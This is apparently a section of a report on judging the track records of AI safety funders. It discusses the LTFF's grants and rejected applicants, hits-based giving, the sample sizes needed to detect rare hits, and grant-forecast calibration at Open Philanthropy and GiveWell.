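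Giving What We Can had evaluated the LTFF but decided that it could not apply the result to a successor with new staff. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), by the LTFF's outgoing lead, similarly describes the fund's track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement. A full count of its grants should therefore record who recommended each one, as the April 2019 report did. Some of the fund's managers plan to continue making grants elsewhere, including through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, and donors there could still use the record.

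### What a complete list of grants leaves out

A grant portfolio includes only the projects a funder accepted. Bergal and colleagues gave the LTFF's acceptance rate as 37.4 per cent, counting applications that managers rejected without a full evaluation. For 327 funded projects, that implies roughly 550 rejected ones. Some of the rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, some will have done the work unpaid, and many will have given up. If the rejected projects did nearly as well as the funded ones, a high success rate would show that the fund had promising applicants, but would not be evidence that its money or its choices made much difference.

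The LTFF's first round under its new managers offers an unusually good chance to learn what promising applicants did without a grant, by following their later careers. More than 50 smaller projects applied in November 2018, and the fund supported three of them with a total of $45,500. It had rushed the round to finish before the main season for donations. EA Funds reported that many applications had looked promising but that managers had no time to evaluate them properly, and that they would have been interested in giving smaller projects about $250,000. The fund did not spend all the money it had available. Some applicants therefore missed out because managers ran out of time, a reason that had little to do with the quality of their projects. Comparing them with the three that received money would be too small a study to settle anything, and some may have received a grant in the next round.

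Only the LTFF, or an evaluator with access to its records, can trace what happened to these applicants, because the fund has not published their names. *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, but the fund's managers turned them into fictional examples to protect the applicants. The examples show what kinds of projects fell near the threshold, but readers can't use them to find out how the real projects turned out.

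No funder has a list of the projects that people never submitted. Lundin argues that the number of people who try to found an organisation depends partly on how much they would have to give up to try, since most founders must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. Those who take the safe job submit no application. An evaluator could roughly estimate how many there are by asking former participants in training programmes whether they had considered starting a project, what stopped them, and whether anyone else went on to do it.

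## What a success rate says when a few grants carry most of the value

A success rate gives a grant that transformed the field the same weight as one that paid for a competent workshop, so even a funder that traced every grant and every rejected applicant could misjudge its record. Suppose two funders each make 100 grants of the same size. At the first, 60 grants produce 5 units of value each and the other 40 produce nothing. At the second, 40 grants produce 5 units each, one produces 1,000 and the other 59 produce nothing. The first funder has the higher success rate, 60 per cent against 41 per cent, but the second has produced four times as much value, 1,200 units against 300.

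### The case for long shots, and the reply

Explaining Open Philanthropy's thinking in 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the two people who approved its grants, compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other had a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average, even though the first kind of grant always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in ten. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy was of the second kind, because philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public, and ideas with strong evidence are often already funded.

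If he is right, most failures also teach a funder very little, as Davis argued in 2018.

Karnofsky's evidence was a set of historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that many people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick, by one author's account, was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He conceded in a footnote that survivorship bias might affect such examples and that the number of failed projects for each success was unclear. But he thought the pool of comparable donors was small, since each of these donors would probably have appeared on a short list of prominent funders interested in their issue. That makes it less likely that he had picked a few lucky donors out of thousands, but it doesn't show how many equally prominent donors achieved nothing on other issues.

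The reply to Karnofsky is that long shots are worth funding only if enough of them succeed. Let p be the chance of a hit, V the value of a hit, and v the value of a safe grant that costs the same. Leaving smaller successes aside, long shots do more good on average when:

pV > v

In Karnofsky's example V is ten times v, so p has to be above 10 per cent for the long shots to do better than the safe grant. If the staff believe p is 10 per cent but it is really 5, their long shots prevent 250 deaths per $1 million, half as many as the safe grant. A participant in the 2024 discussion of LTFF grants asked whether funders were getting any hits. The participant also wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards which grants to judge as long shots.

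The funder, Coefficient Giving, has since described three hits in *Hits-Based Giving*: a protein-design laboratory whose leader won a Nobel Prize in 2024, the campaign to allow more housing in American cities, and the campaigns against caged hens. It also acknowledges disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives and advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the proposed funding. None of these examples is an AI safety grant, and there is no count of hits or disappointments. Coefficient Giving also says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and visible outputs. It should therefore be able to report how many AI safety grantees reached their goals, even if it is too early to tell which grants were hits.

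Peter Hurford tried to test the general claim in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), which offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question. One idea was to take the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000, add up the value of their biggest hits and divide by everything they had spent. A later version would have compared 40 large foreign-aid grants, half from funders that took long shots and half from funders that preferred proven methods. Judges would have ranked the grants without knowing who funded them. Hurford gave up in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000. Forty grants would also have been too few if hits are as rare as one in 100.

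### How large a sample a hit rate needs

If each grant has the same chance p of being a hit, independently of the others, the chance that a review of n grants contains no hit is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of a funder's grants are hits, a review of 23 grants, the number Sempere examined, will contain no hits 79 per cent of the time. A reviewer who finds none can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only hit rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or about 12 per cent. The reviewer therefore can't distinguish a funder that never has a hit from one with a hit rate of 10 per cent.

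A funder with a 1 per cent hit rate would need to review 299 grants to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one hit. The LTFF has made more than 820 grants, which is enough for a rough estimate of its hit rate. If eight of them were hits, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate would be roughly 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. Comparing two funders takes far more grants. A reviewer would need about 2,300 from each to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 2 per cent hit rate from a 1 per cent one.

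A random sample of 100 LTFF grants would give a good estimate of the ordinary success rate, but it would miss all eight hits about 35 per cent of the time. The fund would do better to combine the sample with a search of the whole list for unusually large effects. These should be easier to notice than modest research results, so the search would take less time per grant. The search should also cover serious harm, since a few grants may account for most of that too.

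Hits are also weaker evidence of a grantmaker's skill than they seem. Suppose that 50 grantmakers make 20 grants each, and that every grant has a 1 per cent chance of being a hit whoever picks it. The chance that at least one of the 50 will have two or more hits is about 57 per cent. That person's hit rate would be at least 10 per cent, ten times the true rate, through luck alone. Anyone who picked out the best record and then judged its owner's skill by it would be badly misled.

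A fairer test uses only the grants a grantmaker made after being singled out, and compares them with other people's grants from the same period. Because hits are so rare, even a skilled grantmaker might go years without one. Donors who want evidence sooner will have to look at smaller achievements, and hope that people who are good at picking those are also good at picking hits.

### Four readings of the LTFF result

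Sempere and readers of his review disagreed about what it implied for how much risk the fund should take. Sempere found a success rate of "30 to 40%" intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that results this positive meant the fund was too cautious, though the reader wasn't sure they would still think so after an hour's thought. Another set aside the grants with too little information and saw roughly equal numbers above, at and below expectations, which suggested that the managers had judged their grants' prospects well.

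The reader who suspected too much caution worried that managers who favour projects that look typical or fairly safe might be screening out the rare applications that could have had an enormous effect. The managers' success rate would then rise while the total value of their grants fell. In an extreme case they could do worse than a lottery among all applicants, although the reader thought it implausible that the LTFF had done so.

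Another participant replied that a low success rate is encouraging only if applications consist of a few enormously valuable projects, many worthless ones and some safe ones of little value. A funder with many successes would then be

choosing safe projects and missing the most valuable ones. But most organisations' results lie somewhere along a scale, and a grantee that repeatedly fails to achieve even modest results probably has less chance of a great success as well.

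None of them could settle the matter with Sempere's five categories, because the highest included both grants that slightly beat expectations and grants that changed the field. One reader wanted another category for extreme successes, and Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories. Another reader pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99 per cent of the impact, and that Sempere might even have judged that grant to fall short. The reader who had raised the worry about caution eventually accepted that the share of grants above or below expectations had no straightforward implication for that worry.

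Each reading needs evidence that the review did not contain.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Disappointing | The managers had expected more successes, and those they got were small |
| About the right risk | A few successes were worth more than safer grants would have been for the same money |
| Too cautious | The managers turned down riskier projects that had more value on average |
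| Good judgement of prospects | The managers had written down chances of success that matched the results |

The fund's records may contain some of this evidence. Of the 17 grants with a verdict, 11 met or beat expectations. If the managers gave each of the 17 a 90 per cent chance of success, they expected about 15 successes and were overconfident. If they gave each a 30 per cent chance, they expected about five, and their pessimism may have led them to reject good projects. Their −5 to +5 ratings of applications don't show how likely they thought success was, because a high rating could mean either a likely success or an unlikely but very valuable one.

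### Scoring grants against earlier forecasts

Written forecasts also let a funder learn from failed long shots. The funder can add up the probabilities of success it gave to a group of grants and compare the total with the number of hits. If it gave each of 100 grants a 5 per cent chance of success, it should expect about five hits. The chance of getting none would be 0.6 per cent if the forecasts were right and the grants independent, so 100 failures would be strong evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. The evidence would be weaker if many grants could fail for the same reason, such as a change of government that ended several policy projects.

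Staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results across all the causes the funder supported. When recommending a grant, staff could add predictions in an optional section of the form, each with a probability and a date. After approval, the predictions went into a database, and staff later marked them true or false.

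By March 2022 the database held 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. Staff had marked 743 as true or false, which is 26 per cent of all the predictions and 55 per cent of those that were ready.

| Stated chance | Predictions scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
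| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Prieto judged the staff reasonably well calibrated except when they were more than 90 per cent confident, though only eight scored predictions fell in that group. A reader of the study's EA Forum copy noticed signs of overconfidence at both ends of the scale, where unlikely events happened more often than predicted and likely ones less often. A further analysis posted in reply fitted a line to the ten groups of predictions. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and the 95 per cent range for the slope was 0.77 to 1.00 after rounding, which suggests mild overconfidence.

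Good calibration doesn't require much foresight. About half of the predictions came true, so someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose between grants. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The staff scored 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50 per cent. Most of the staff had spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast.

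Of the 1,345 predictions that were ready to be scored, 382 had come true and 602 had not been scored, so the share that came true could be from 28 to 73 per cent. This range is somewhat too wide, because some of the 602 concerned grants that never happened or depended on conditions that were not met. Many of the others were waiting for a decision on renewal. Prieto warned that the unscored predictions might not resemble the scored ones. He also warned that staff usually scored their own predictions, which could have led them to choose easy questions or interpret unclear results in their favour.

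A more basic limitation of the study as a test of hits-based giving is that the examples Prieto gives are mostly milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months or have staff in two more European countries. One forecast was that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which its own staff would decide. Only 44 of the scored predictions had a stated chance of 10 per cent or less, the range that matters most for long shots. Their average stated chance was 6 per cent and five came true, but five or more would come true about one time in eight even if 6 per cent was correct. Prieto gave no separate result for AI safety.

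To test its long shots, a funder would need to define a hit before making each grant and record the hit's probability, its approximate value and the date for judging it. Someone other than the grantmaker should do the scoring. Hits that nobody predicted should also count, as long as the scorer looks for them in every grant and not only in the famous ones.

GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, has gone further in making forecasts public by publishing its predictions on each grant's page, where outsiders can check them. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that 198 of its 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023 had results. Staff were slightly too pessimistic about events they thought unlikely and slightly too optimistic about those they thought likely. Some forecasts had no result because they concerned GiveWell's own analyses, which staff had not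 finished on time. GiveWell planned to repeat the exercise every year and to compare past grants' results with expectations. An AI safety funder could copy the method, though it would have to keep some forecasts about individuals private.

### Which projects to compare with

A funder with no forecasting record has to start from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to suggest how often a new one will succeed. For a new AI safety organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship's charities are a tempting choice because the programme gave a simple estimate in 2022 that two in five were excellent, two in five were modest or unclear, and one in five had closed.

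The same split appeared in early 2023, with different definitions. *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* puts charities that "have already shut down or might in the future" in the last fifth, which combines known closures with a forecast. It puts every first-year charity in the middle group, whatever its prospects. The organisation that made these estimates trains the founders and needs to attract more of them, so the figures are better treated as a summary of its beliefs than as an audited count.

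The chief executive of the programme, now called Ambitious Impact, later gave a lower figure, saying that about a third of its charities become leaders in their fields. He estimated that about one in ten do so among charities founded or incubated by others in the movement. He attributed part of the difference to reputation, because some funders were keener on the programme's charities than on identical ones from elsewhere. The expected success rate therefore differs by a factor of about three depending on which group is used for comparison, and it remains an open question whether either group resembles AI safety.

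There are good reasons to think they don't. The programme's researchers study charity ideas before founders choose one, and many of the charities do work whose results people can count. One update from the charities, for example, is about more than 11,000 health workers in Nigeria. Staff can estimate what such work achieves for each dollar and compare it with the best existing charities, which also helps them notice early when a project is failing. AI safety has no agreed way to make such estimates, so a research group may publish well for years without anyone knowing whether its work will make a future system safer.

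A high survival rate may also be the wrong aim for this kind of work. Replying to a reader of *After launch*, someone speaking for the programme said that its average impact could improve even if more charities closed, as long as more also had large wins, especially in policy. Much of AI safety is policy or research, so its funders might reasonably accept more failures than funders of health charities would.

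Technology start-ups are another possible comparison. In a forum discussion, the founder of a new AI safety laboratory argued that start-ups often fail because many talented people pursue the same good ideas, whereas few people work on AI safety and more of the easy progress remains. The founder thought academic laboratories might be a closer match. The argument about competition could be right, but the founder had an obvious interest in a hopeful comparison, and a start-up at least learns from its customers whether it is making something useful.

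The best reference class for a new grant is probably the same funder's earlier grants for the same type of work. Sempere thought this comparison might predict results fairly well. In his review, grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered what they promised, and individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations to compare. Only one grant paid for someone to learn new skills, so the review gives almost no evidence about such grants, which have since become a common use of AI safety money.
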